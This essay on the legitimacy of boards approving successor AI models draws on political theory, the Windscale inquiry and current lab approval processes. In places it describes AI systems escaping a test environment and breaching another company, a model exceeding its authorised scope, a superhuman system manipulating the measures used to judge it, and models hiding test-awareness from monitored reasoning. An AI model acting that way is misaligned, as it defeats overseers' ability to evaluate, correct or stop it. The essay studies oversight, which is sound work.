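That is a good reason to require two votes a month apart, but it does not justify giving up the vote altogether. Ulysses knew what temptation he was guarding against, and his crew untied him once they had passed the island. Germany's unamendable clauses protect people's power to choose their government, whereas a community that gave a successor final authority would use the same device to end that power. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster reconsidered the comparison because people who write constitutions often want to bind others, not themselves.

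### Why independent central banks are acceptable

Many governments bind themselves by letting an independent central bank set interest rates, because ministers would be tempted to cut rates before an election and leave the inflation until afterwards. Few voters can follow the bank's economic models, and the public cannot vote its governor out.

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, explains in *Unelected Power* (2018) when this kind of delegation is acceptable. Legislators must be able to state the goal. The public's preferences about it should be fairly settled but hard for politicians to stick to. The agency's tools should be known to work, and outside experts should be able to judge how it uses them. The agency should not make major choices about a society's values, about who gains and who loses, or about who holds political power. The legislature must be able to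 oversee it.

A central bank with a 2% inflation target can meet most of these conditions, though interest rates affect savers and borrowers differently. A successor that only designed batteries could meet them too. A superhuman successor probably could not, because nobody could state a single goal for it, no outside expert could judge a design they couldn't understand, and its owner would gain a great deal of power.

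The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit would ask whether people can effectively challenge the bank. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that people are free only if nobody has uncontrolled power to interfere with them. A slave with a kind master is not free, because the master could change his mind. To control those who hold power, people need reasons they can dispute, a way to raise the dispute and a body that will hear it fairly. An economist who thinks rates are too high can dispute the reasons in the bank's published minutes, and legislators can change its mandate if they agree with her.

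Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defined accountability similarly in "Analysing and Assessing Accountability" (2007). Someone is accountable to a forum if they have to explain and justify their conduct to it, the forum can question and judge them, and they may face consequences.

### When the checks fail together

In an April 2026 preprint, Tony Rost divides Bovens's account into transparency, answerability and sanctions. For example, a central bank publishes minutes, its governor testifies to legislators, and politicians can appoint someone else when the governor's term ends. Rost's main observation is that these checks are largely independent. If the minutes are obscure, a legislator whose staff include economists can still see that inflation is at 8%, ask the governor why, and oppose his reappointment.

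Rost then considers a superhuman AI system with authority over one limited field, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. People can override or dissolve it, it needs regular reauthorisation, and it at least tries to do its job. He argues that publication, justification and sanctions would all weaken as checks on the system at once. Each depends on the overseers' ability to evaluate the system for themselves. Even if the system published everything and gave justifications on demand, its overseers could not interpret what it published or tell a good justification from a bad one. They could impose sanctions, but would not know when to, and the system might be able to evade them.

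Suppose each check alone missed 20% of serious failures. Three independent checks would together miss only 0.8%, but three that relied on the same evaluation would still miss 20%, just as a second review that copies the first catches nothing new.

Overseers might try to judge the system by its results and ignore its reasoning, as Raz's captain judges a pilot. Rost replies that a superhuman system could foresee which measures they would use and influence those measures. It might also be the only one able to tell whether the measures still captured what people cared about, in which case the overseers would need its help to decide whether to trust it.

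Rost applies six tests: accountability, legitimacy, whether people can correct the system or shut it down, whether it dominates them in Pettit's sense, whether its authority stays limited to what it is needed for, and whether the rest of government could cope if it failed. He finds deep failures in four. Better institutions might limit the system's authority and keep one failure from bringing down everything else, but he thinks legitimacy and domination require new political theory. He expects technical progress could solve the accountability and shutdown problems, though he concedes that the joint failure of the three checks looks more permanent.

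Rost's example of a powerful official who accepted correction is Cincinnatus, whom the Romans made dictator in 458 BC. Cincinnatus dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned, well before the six-month limit. Rost thinks the arrangement worked because a dictator was not much more capable than other Romans and had to live among them afterwards. A superhuman system's authority would be more likely to spread. Legislators might give it more tasks because it had done the first ones well, it might exceed its mandate in an emergency and win approval later, or the boundaries of its field might be too vague to enforce. If legislators kept adding tasks, each extension could be democratic even if together they left elected politicians with little to decide.

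Rost considers the objection that he has rigged the result by taking his tests from democratic theory. He answers that the same tests give mixed results for existing institutions, and that central banks largely pass the test of accountability. This shows that the tests can be passed, but someone like Arneson, who judges a government by its results, would still reject several of them. Rost also assumes only one system. He accepts that several systems with different aims might check each other, which would weaken his conclusions about domination and resilience.

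The sanctions may also be more robust than Rost suggests. If a system's authority lapses every year unless legislators renew it, they can end that authority even if they cannot evaluate the system. They might do so at the wrong time, but they would not need the system's help. This would protect them only if the system could not resist and they could manage without it.

Rost writes about AI that governs, whereas the nine directors oversee a company run by people, who can hand over documents, answer questions and lose their jobs. These checks can still reveal whether the head of research is lying or has cut corners on tests, but not a flaw he doesn't know about in a design he can't follow. The threat of dismissal will not help him find such a flaw. The rest of Rost's argument would apply once the successor took over work that people had used to keep it in check.

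### Three approvals in a row

The danger is easier to see in a series of approvals than in a single one. Suppose the nine directors approve three successors, Ash, Birch and Cedar, a year apart. The current model designs and recommends Ash. Ash then designs and recommends Birch, and Birch does the same for Cedar.

| Model | Who recommends it | What it does | What people need to reverse the approval |
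|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | The current model, whose advice staff can still test | Research in a closed data centre, and later the company's safety tests | Staff who can switch it off and go back to the current model |
| Birch | Ash | Runs the company's security, and hospitals start to depend on it | Ash's help in finding out what is wrong and replacing Birch |
| Cedar | Birch | Runs software that most of the economy depends on | Birch's help, and perhaps Cedar's cooperation |

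To withdraw an approval, people must be able to notice that something is wrong, switch the model off and manage without it, all without relying on a successor that they might also need to switch off. At first they can do this with Ash. The staff who tested the current model can compare its predictions about Ash with what Ash does, and if they are unhappy they can go back to the old model the same afternoon.

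By the time of the second vote, Ash runs the safety tests and the people who used to run them have moved to other jobs. If Birch later behaves strangely, the directors will have to ask Ash whether Birch is dangerous, although Ash designed and recommended it. If they distrust both and switch them off, the hospitals will lose a system they depend on and nobody will know how to replace it.

Ash is therefore the last system whose approval people can withdraw without help, and they can do so only until Birch takes over. The vote on Birch also decides whether people give up that ability. The directors might not notice this, because the papers would look much like those for Ash, and a year of good work by Ash would make it easier to say yes.

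Mistakes can also accumulate. Suppose the current model is sound, that a sound model recommends a sound successor 95% of the time, and that a flawed model always recommends a flawed one. The chance that Cedar is sound is then 0.95³, or about 86%. If staff could catch 80% of flawed successors at every vote without rejecting any sound ones, and the company replaced the ones they caught, the chance would rise to about 97%. If they could do this only for Ash, the chance would be about 89%.

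When an approval becomes irreversible depends on how people use the models, not on how many they have approved. If the company had put Ash in charge of its security on the first day, people might have been unable to withdraw even the first approval. If it kept a human testing team and the hospitals kept staff who could work without Birch, people might be able to withdraw even the second. The company could find out by switching Birch off for a week every few months, much as hospitals test their backup generators. If the hospitals could not cope, the directors would learn that their approval had become permanent, even if its terms allowed them to cancel it at any time.

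People could switch Cedar off as a precaution without understanding it, but they would need a switch that no model controlled and a way to live without Cedar. The directors would have the best chance of securing both before they voted on Birch.

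## When approval becomes mere legitimation

By the time the nine directors vote on Cedar, a vote against it may change nothing. They could still meet, read the papers and sign the minutes, and outsiders might well believe that the board had made a decision, because a real approval can look exactly the same from outside. The vote would then be mere legitimation.

### Weber's concept and Beetham's complaint

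In *Economy and Society* (1922), the German sociologist Max Weber argued that people obey rulers even when nobody is forcing them to because they believe the ruler has a right to command. They may believe this because of tradition, the ruler's extraordinary gifts or the legal rules that gave him the post. Stone and Mittelstadt quote Weber as basing authority on "a belief by virtue of which persons exercising authority are lent prestige". This is perceived legitimacy. A sociologist studying why drivers pay the man in the vest needs no other concept, as long as she does not mistake it for legitimacy itself. According to Stone and Mittelstadt, the philosopher Arthur Applbaum thinks Weber knew the difference and later readers blurred it.

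In *The Legitimation of Power* (1991), the British political theorist David Beetham blamed Weber for treating legitimacy as just belief. If that were right, he argued, a government that lost its legitimacy would have only a public relations problem. Beetham thought this absurd, since people usually stop believing in a government because of how it came to power or what it does. On his account, power is legitimate to the extent that those who hold it follow established rules, rulers and ruled share beliefs that justify those rules, and people show their consent through actions such as voting or swearing an oath.

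Beetham's concept is closer to moral standing than Weber's, but power can satisfy it and still lack moral standing. If masters and servants all believe that birth determines rank, and the servants swear loyalty, the masters do well by Beetham's criteria. Anyone who thinks the servants are wronged will want a stricter standard. Beetham's advice is still useful because it directs attention to what an approval consisted of rather than what people think of it.

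According to Stone and Mittelstadt, people's beliefs about whether a system is legitimate are an especially poor guide to whether it is when the system is automated. People become reluctant to question an institution they depend on every day, and computers seem objective. Companies also keep many automated systems secret. Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron all had good reputations until their misconduct became public. Stone and Mittelstadt still support measuring these beliefs, because a company that needs public support may change its behaviour to keep it. Campaigners used that need to put pressure on Nike and Apple over sweatshops.

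### A chance to speak after the decision

In "Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice" (1990), the psychologists Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested what makes people think a decision is fair. They gave 179 undergraduates a scheduling task and a target for how much of it to complete. Some students could say what they thought of the target before the experimenter settled it. Others could speak only after the experimenter had decided, when their opinions could no longer change the target. The rest had no chance to speak.

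The students who spoke beforehand thought the procedure was fairest, but those who spoke too late still thought it was fairer than those who never spoke did. Feeling some control explained only part of the benefit of speaking. Lind and his colleagues concluded that people also value a hearing for its own sake, perhaps because it shows that others see them as full members of the group.

Nobody tricked the students who spoke too late, and it was reasonable for them to prefer an experimenter who listens. But the result is a problem for anyone who measures legitimacy with a questionnaire, because a consultation that could not change anything would score better than no consultation. A company could get some of the benefit of asking the public by asking after it had decided. This would be risky, because other psychologists, including Robert Folger, have found that people who suspect a sham can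 end up more resentful than if nobody had asked them. Late consultation might also satisfy people less when the decision is about a successor than when it is about a target in a laboratory.

### A hundred days at Windscale

In March 1977 the state-owned company British Nuclear Fuels Limited (BNFL) applied to build a plant at Windscale, on the Cumbrian coast, to recover uranium and plutonium from used reactor fuel. Peter Shore, the environment secretary, took the decision away from the county council and asked a High Court judge, Roger Parker, to hold a public inquiry. Shore told Parliament that BNFL, much of British industry, many trade unions and the Japanese government had not welcomed the delay (Hansard). *The Windscale Inquiry* (Parker, 1978) records 100 days of hearings, 146 witnesses and about 1,500 documents.

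The Guardian (1978) quotes Shore as saying that planning inquiries have no "terms of reference" as such, but the official notice listed points for Parker to consider, from public safety to road traffic. Parker then posed three questions. Should Britain reprocess this kind of fuel at all? If so, should it do so at Windscale? Should the plant be about twice as big as Britain needed, so that it could take foreign fuel? Objectors could answer no to all three, or "not yet", or yes with conditions. They could also raise nuclear weapons, terrorism and civil liberties, which an ordinary planning inquiry would have left out.

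The sociologist Brian Wynne nevertheless described the inquiry as a ritual in *Rationality and Ritual* (1982). He had taken part in it for an objectors' group called Network for Nuclear Concern. He objected less to the range of topics than to what counted as an answer. In his account, Parker treated the dispute as a search for facts that an impartial judge could discover by hearing witnesses, but many objectors were asking whether the institutions that ran nuclear power deserved trust and what sort of future the plant would commit the country to. The inquiry tended to turn these concerns into claims about radiation doses and accidents, on which BNFL's experts had the advantage. Walter Patterson (1978), of the campaign group Friends of the Earth, similarly called the plant a "profoundly political issue" in a letter to *The Spectator*.

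Parts of Parker's report fit Wynne's description well. Barry Shorthouse, a witness for the objectors, thought BNFL was taking too big a step, because its only pilot plant using fully radioactive material was one five-thousandth of the final size. Parker preferred the evidence of BNFL's designer, whom he found very impressive, and relied on government inspectors to check the design. Yet a few pages earlier he had written that the inspectors, whose competence the objectors had disputed, needed at least as much expertise as the designers, and that nobody had satisfied him that they had it. He also declined to reach a conclusion on the morality of the plant.

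There is still a good case for the inquiry. In *After Parker*, Greenhalgh, a former director of the industry's British Nuclear Forum, reports that the objectors had 84 witnesses and 40 of the 100 days, while BNFL had 17 witnesses and 30 days, with another 10 for its supporters. When experts could test a factual claim, Parker insisted that they do so, using methods both sides had agreed on. One objector suggested that lakes supplying Manchester contained radioactive tritium. The samples had so little that a person would have had to drink at least 10,000 litres a day to reach the international limit.

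The hearings also embarrassed the people who ran the site. When Florence Corkhill, a retired district nurse, gave evidence on the sixtieth day, it emerged that some of the people who would have to act in an emergency did not know they had any duties. Parker criticised a government statement that the most exposed members of the public had generally received only a "small fraction" of the radiation limit, because the heaviest eaters of local fish had reached 44% of it in 1976. BNFL also chaired a local committee whose tasks included reassuring the public, but local witnesses, including a councillor, had never heard of it.

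Parker recommended approval. Shore announced in Hansard's *Windscale inquiry report* that he would authorise the plant through a special order, which Parliament could vote down. In May 1978 MPs supported the plant by 224 votes to 80. The Liberal leader David Steel argued in Hansard's *Windscale special development order* that Britain's own reactor programme did not require a decision so soon, and that information on safety and waste storage was still inadequate. Greenhalgh thinks it was sensible for the inquiry to settle the facts and for elected politicians to make the choice of values.

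But MPs could only accept or reject the order, and the report they relied on did not cover everything that objectors had said. According to Greenhalgh, the economist David Pearce complained that Parker had left out the objectors' full arguments for a society with less economic growth. Another MP, Tom Litterick, said the chapter on terrorism gave too little detail for the public to tell whether Shore's judgement was sound. Shore sympathised but could see no way to avoid the need for secrecy. Litterick suggested a closed sitting of the House.

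The plant did not open until 1994. A UK parliamentary motion in the 1993–94 session declared that BNFL's 1977 case no longer held, because the price of uranium had collapsed and countries were phasing out the fast breeder reactors that would have used the plutonium. Objectors had argued in 1977 that Britain would probably never need the plant. A real approval can still turn out to be a mistake, but by 1993 BNFL had finished the building, and changing course had become much more expensive.

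### The official who has the final say

Governments that use algorithms to help decide who gets bail or welfare benefits often promise that a human official will have the final say. In "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms" (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people are generally unable to do what the policies expect of them. They miss the algorithm's mistakes, and when they overrule it, they often make the decision worse. The promise of oversight also makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed algorithm that it would otherwise have struggled to defend. If something goes wrong, the agency and its supplier can blame the official.

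Green would require an agency to show, before adopting an algorithm, that the algorithm is appropriate and that there is evidence the proposed oversight works. The public could then review and reject the plan. This is also a kind of ratification, but it happens before the agency relies on the system, and the people who approve the plan do not have to catch individual errors.

Later evidence supports Green's doubts about individual officials. In an experiment by Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system (*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, 2025). They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Their choices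 were less biased when they had the fair system. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted more guidance on when to overrule the AI. Better guidance might therefore help, but merely requiring a person to make the final decision does not.

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In "Moral Crumple Zones" (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argued that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, protecting the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A light on the control panel went out, and the operators took this to mean that a valve had closed. But the light showed only that the control system had signaled the valve to close, and the valve was stuck open. Much of the early blame fell on the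 operators.

In a 2022 study in *Scientific Reports*, Niek Beckers and colleagues found something similar when they asked people about crashes involving partly automated cars. People mostly blamed the driver, even though they recognised that automation had made the crash harder to avoid. Some operators do deserve part of the blame. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver had been looking at her phone, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, although it had disabled the emergency braking system that came with the car.

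### Four conditions

If a board signed off a successor whose design it could neither inspect nor change, it could end up in much the same position as these operators. Windscale was a better process than that, but Wynne's criticism still has some force. Taken together, the cases suggest that approval by people entitled to give it is empty unless it meets four conditions:

1. Refusal is a live option.
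2. The answer would change if the relevant facts did.
3. The ratifiers can alter the question.
4. Responsibility follows power.

Meeting these conditions does not give anyone standing they lacked. A farmer's neighbour could study the parking arrangements carefully and be free to refuse, but he still would have no standing to approve parking in the farmer's field.

Suppose a hospital asks a committee of doctors and patients to approve software that decides which emergency patients to treat first. The committee studies the test results properly, it can insist on changes, and the managers will answer for any failures. The committee votes yes, but the software would start on Monday even if it refused, because the hospital has signed a contract it cannot get out of and dismissed the nurses who used to do the job.

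A hospital committee may sincerely approve of software that it has no power to reject. John Locke imagined a man who wakes up in a locked room with someone he has been longing to talk to, and who stays gladly although he could not leave. His pleasure in the company does not give anyone permission to lock the door. Similarly, the committee's vote is good evidence that it likes the software, but the vote cannot count as permission because the hospital never gave the committee the power to refuse.

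The Windscale inquiry did better than this. BNFL got permission for some storage facilities before the inquiry, but only on condition that it would return any fuel it received if the main application failed. That made it easier for the government to refuse the main application. Eurajoki's council could also have refused the nuclear waste repository.

Now suppose that the committee can veto the software but will approve it whatever the test results, because its members trust the chief executive and want to go home. Then nobody has looked after the patients, which is what the committee is there to do.

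This condition is too strict for people who decide only for themselves. A woman can let a friend paint her kitchen green on a whim, and her permission counts even if no fact about paint would have changed her mind. People who decide for others need better reasons. Whether a committee with a long record of approvals is negligent depends on how it would have voted on a bad proposal, since every proposal it approved might have been good.

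The condition should also be limited to what someone could find out with reasonable effort, including how much remains unknown. If it covered facts that nobody could have discovered, no approval of a drug would count. The committee does not have to understand the software's design as long as bad results would reach it and change its vote. A successor that deceived its testers would keep bad results from the directors, but the directors could still meet the condition if they treated the risk of deception as a relevant fact and were ready to refuse because of it.

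People who are free to refuse a proposal may still leave most of the decision to whoever writes it. The economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal showed this with a model in 1978. Suppose a typical voter wants her town to spend £100 a head on schools, and dislikes overspending and underspending equally. If she rejects the school board's proposal, spending will fall to £40. She will vote for anything between £40 and £160, because it is closer to £100 than £40 is. A board that likes large budgets can propose £159 and win. If rejection meant £10 instead of £40, the board could win with £189.

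The voters in this model know the facts, can refuse and can hold the board to account. Their approval of £159 over £40 carries some weight, but the board cannot claim that they wanted £159, because they would have settled on £100 if they could have amended the proposal. The worse the consequences of refusal, the further the board's proposal can be from what voters want and still pass. An AI company has the same advantage if it persuades the public that the only alternative to its successor system is a reckless rival's, whether or not it is right about the rival.

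The wording of a question can undermine approval even more. In January 1978, Chile's military government asked voters, in a single question, to support General Pinochet against "international aggression" and to reaffirm the government's legitimacy. A Chilean who resented foreign criticism but wanted an elected government could not express both views, so a yes vote would have been very weak evidence of support for the government even if the campaign had been free and the count honest.

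Many referendums are surely valid even though nobody can amend the question in a polling booth. Other people can alter it on the voters' behalf. In British Columbia, for example, a citizens' assembly chose the voting system that went to a referendum. A referendum may also be valid if voters can reject the proposal and reasonably expect a different one. At Windscale, the objectors could argue for delay or preconditions, and Parker recommended a limit on the plant's capacity. MPs had much less room to change the proposal.

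**Responsibility.** In the last case, the hospital committee has the power to refuse. It considers the evidence and changes the plan so that the software only advises nurses. After the committee approves the plan, the supplier alters the software every week without telling anyone, and its contract frees it from liability. The nurses are too busy to question the software's advice. When a patient dies, the hospital disciplines the nurse who followed the advice. The committee's approval makes the supplier's choices look like the committee's, although the committee never approved those choices and cannot do anything about them.

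This condition is the easiest of the four to overstate, because an approval can remain valid despite some unfairness in who gets blamed. If a town votes to build a bridge and the contractor later blames a foreman for its own mistake, the foreman has a grievance, but the vote is still valid. Approval becomes empty when the people who control the outcome answer to no one for departing from what the ratifiers approved, because the limits the ratifiers set then have no effect.

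### In defence of ceremony

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann would have thought this test misses what procedures are for. In *Legitimation durch Verfahren* ("Legitimation through Procedure", 1969), he argued that modern states make far too many decisions for people to be convinced that each one is right. States instead need people to be generally ready to accept decisions before knowing what they will be. Trials, elections and hearings help to produce this readiness. Because the outcome is uncertain, participants have a reason to play their parts, and doing so commits them to the procedure. Someone who loses may keep complaining, but will find it hard to get others to join in.

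The aftermath of the Windscale inquiry fits Luhmann's theory surprisingly well. Greenhalgh quotes the barrister for Friends of the Earth as saying, towards the end of the inquiry, that his clients accepted its integrity and independence "without limitations or hesitation". When Parker's report came out, the group accused him of "a marked asymmetry of judgement". Seventeen of the objectors' witnesses complained to *The Times* that he had misunderstood, misrepresented, distorted or ignored their evidence. In the Commons, the MP Arthur Palmer said that the anti-nuclear side had lost on the facts and was now attacking the inquiry instead. This charge was easy to bring because Friends of the Earth had earlier praised the inquiry.

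Acceptance of this kind is valuable because a country would struggle to build anything or close anything down if the losing side never gave up. Some ceremonies are also harmless because people know the decision has already been made. No British monarch has refused to approve a bill since 1708, and hardly anyone thinks the monarch's approval, rather than Parliament's decision, makes a new law legitimate.

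But Luhmann was explaining how people come to accept decisions, and a procedure could win acceptance for a bad decision as well as for a good one. By that standard, the students who spoke too late would count as a small success. His account also requires the outcome to be uncertain, because people who know the result in advance have little reason to take part. A company that had already decided to build a successor could therefore win acceptance through a hearing only by hiding that decision. If people found out, they might reject later hearings, even honest ones. After the Windscale inquiry, the magazine *New Ecologist* published a call for opponents of nuclear power to boycott the next inquiry and turn to non-violent civil disobedience, although Windscale had been far from a sham.

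A more practical defence of formal approval is that a signature identifies whom to hold responsible. After Enron and other accounting scandals, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required the chief executives and finance chiefs of American public companies to certify their financial reports personally. They can go to prison for knowingly certifying a false one. No chief executive checks every invoice, but those who must sign have a strong reason to ask questions and to make their subordinates vouch for their own figures. If the nine directors had to certify personally that they had read the admission on page 31 and asked about it, they would probably read it more carefully.

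That is a good reason to demand signatures, but it does not make an empty approval legitimate, because someone can be responsible for a decision he had no right to make. The threat of prison also works on a chief executive because she can replace an accountant, tighten the controls or refuse to sign. It could make the nine directors more careful about which tests they order, who can switch the model off and when work has to stop. It could even frighten them into refusing. But if they signed a statement that the design was safe when nobody could understand it, they would mainly be protecting whoever had asked them to sign.

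## Who approves frontier AI models now, and what they are shown

No real board has yet faced the nine directors' vote, but companies release new models every few months, and someone has to decide whether each one is safe enough. As of December 2026, that person is nearly always an executive at the company that built the model. Boards more often oversee these decisions than make them, and regulators mostly act after a release, if at all.

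### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Under the version that took effect on 8 July, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. Staff draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member who runs the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the company's plans can go ahead. They send the report and their decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only afterwards.

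The Trust is an independent body that is supposed to hold Anthropic to its mission. Its members include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, who joined in October, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. When Anthropic (2026) announced Bernanke's appointment, it said that trustees own no shares in the company. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports, based on Anthropic's stock-market filing, that the Trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors but cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. The Trust could stop a release by replacing the directors who allowed it, but this would be slow.

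The board and the Trust get a vote only when what Anthropic calls a marginal risk analysis plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. For example, a report might find that AI models are making biological weapons dangerously easy to build, but argue that withdrawing Claude would achieve little because three rivals sell something just as capable. Both bodies would have to approve that report. They therefore have a vote when the danger is greatest, but also when refusing looks most pointless, because the case for going ahead is that other companies would cause the harm anyway.

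Anthropic has extra rules for models that could automate AI research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled and automation is a plausible reason. METR's central estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic was also a doubling. But METR measured progress on well-defined tasks against a different baseline, and Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. When a model has crossed it, an outside expert must review the Risk Report, but only if the public version omits so much that readers could not judge its conclusions.

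The Trust approves the choice of reviewer and can request a review in other cases. Anthropic added these powers in April. The reviewer may receive the report a week after the board does and then has 30 days to comment, so the directors could vote up to five weeks before they read an outside opinion. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the vote and may require this later.

Anthropic warns that by the time a model crosses the threshold, AI systems might be doing much of the analysis behind the risk assessment and be capable of manipulating the evidence. In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote in its log of changes to the policy that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold it used then, but that it was becoming harder to rule out a crossing with confidence, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. A director who reads that a model has not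 crossed the threshold is therefore relying on someone's judgement rather than a measurement.

A new model does not need its own Risk Report. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to its *Announcements* page. The policy required it to publish a separate analysis of their risks only if it judged them significantly more capable than the models it had already analysed. The public record does not show what, if anything, the directors read before that release.

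### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has a similar structure. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends which safeguards a model needs, and the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. OpenAI made the committee independent in September 2024, under the computer scientist Zico Kolter (*An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024). The committee can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it, under terms OpenAI agreed with California's attorney general when it restructured in October 2025. Anthropic's policy gives its board less power than this when it receives an ordinary report, though any board can overrule its executives.

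It is harder to tell when the committee hears about a decision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before outsiders can use it. It adds that these determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee. If "may" means that this is optional, some determinations might reach neither body.

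The rules are also changing. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped an internal cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to attack it. In August, Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI was revising the framework. A day earlier, Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) had covered a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. The dispute matters to a director because it concerns who writes the assessments she relies on and whether they have enough time and independence to report bad news.

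### Why OpenAI released one Astra and held back the next

Two decisions from September 2026 show what this system produces. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was its first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI began releasing it two days later. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities.

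By the end of the month, OpenAI had shelved the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) attributes the decision to internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. In November, OpenAI cited Astra as an example of a model it was holding back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, so the release was postponed and perhaps not permanently refused.

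The two decisions are largely consistent. OpenAI emphasised the danger that people would misuse GPT-6 Astra, and a company can reduce misuse by choosing who gets the full version. Choosing customers carefully helps much less with a model that exceeds its instructions, because it could do so even when an honest customer is using it. In both cases the evidence was about what the model did, and nobody had to understand a model's design to see why one that ignores limits should stay in the laboratory.

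The two decisions are also some of the best available evidence that the facts can affect whether OpenAI approves a model. OpenAI was planning to make money from GPT-6.1 Astra but held it back after seeing bad results. However, it was judging its own product, and outsiders cannot compare the two sets of results to see whether it applied the same standard. The public record also does not make clear who made either decision, or whether the Safety and Security Committee voted on them. The announcement about GPT-6.1 Astra could have read the same whether the committee overruled executives who wanted to release the model or the executives overruled the committee.

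### What a safety case would give a board to read

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants have long had to write them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for doing tasks well. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

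The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists many of the proposed guidelines. Developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating, keep tamper-proof records of what it does, and watch it with a system that can pause the run automatically. They should also track whether the model recognises that it is being tested, and set a level of such recognition that would block further work.

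Suppose the nine directors received such a document about the successor. One section contains the claim that the model cannot get out of its training environment, because the computers have no internet connection, other AI models tried to break out and failed, and a monitor would stop the run if the successor got out. The directors could follow all of this. They could also ask which models had tried to break out. OpenAI sensibly uses teams of its strongest models for this work, but a successor might find a way out that weaker models missed. The guidelines partly address this by recommending the use of saved copies of the model in training as attackers. Those copies are about as capable as the model itself, though if they were deceptive they might not try their hardest.

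According to another section, the successor showed signs of recognising a test in 4% of cases, which is below the company's 5% limit. But if those signs come from the reasoning that the model writes down as it works, a model that recognised a test and did not write this down would lower the figure without being any safer. OpenAI acknowledges the general problem when it says that a model which states its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out. The 4% figure is therefore only as reliable as the evidence that the model writes down what it is thinking, and the directors should examine that evidence next. The choice of 5% as the limit is also partly a value judgement.

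A good safety case would show the directors which claims depend on which evidence. They would then know where to send an auditor, and they could rely on experts for particular claims instead of for the whole conclusion. The safety case would not make an incomprehensible design comprehensible. But if the crucial claim was that the successor's aims were harmless, and only the current model's analysis supported it, the document would at least make that dependence hard to miss.

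OpenAI's guidelines cover only this stage of training. A board deciding whether to let staff or customers use the model would need a further document, because a system that is safe on isolated computers may not be safe in a hospital. OpenAI says it has since added safety cases to its process, but the public has little basis for judging how closely these safety cases follow the proposal.

### Auditors under the White House Accord

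The companies that signed the White House Accord on 29 September agreed to more checks on their work. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers: each company should have internal controls on its models, a team that tests the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator who tests them again, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

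The dates were set later, and much of this structure was still only promised in early December. CNA reports that officials and the companies met on 3 December and agreed that each company would form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026. The companies committed to minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same day to review compliance.

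The National Law Review points out that the Accord does not define who counts as independent, what the auditors must test or whether anyone has to publish their findings. The Accord also does not specify what a committee must do if an auditor finds a serious problem. A committee that had to stop training until the company fixed the problem would be a ratifier with real power, but the Accord would also allow a committee without that power, which could simply note the finding and ask for an update later. The Accord mentions that it may make sense to turn these steps into law "over time", and a legislature could then decide what a committee must do.

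### Evaluators inside the building

In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which will examine its models from within the company. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they will see some unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the task. METR will look at the company's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI presented the work as part of its commitments under the Accord.

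Apollo's task is closest to what the directors would want to know. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six people will spend four months assessing four claims:

1. Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers.
2. Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it while staff were using them.
4. If a model reasoned about it, monitors could detect that reasoning.

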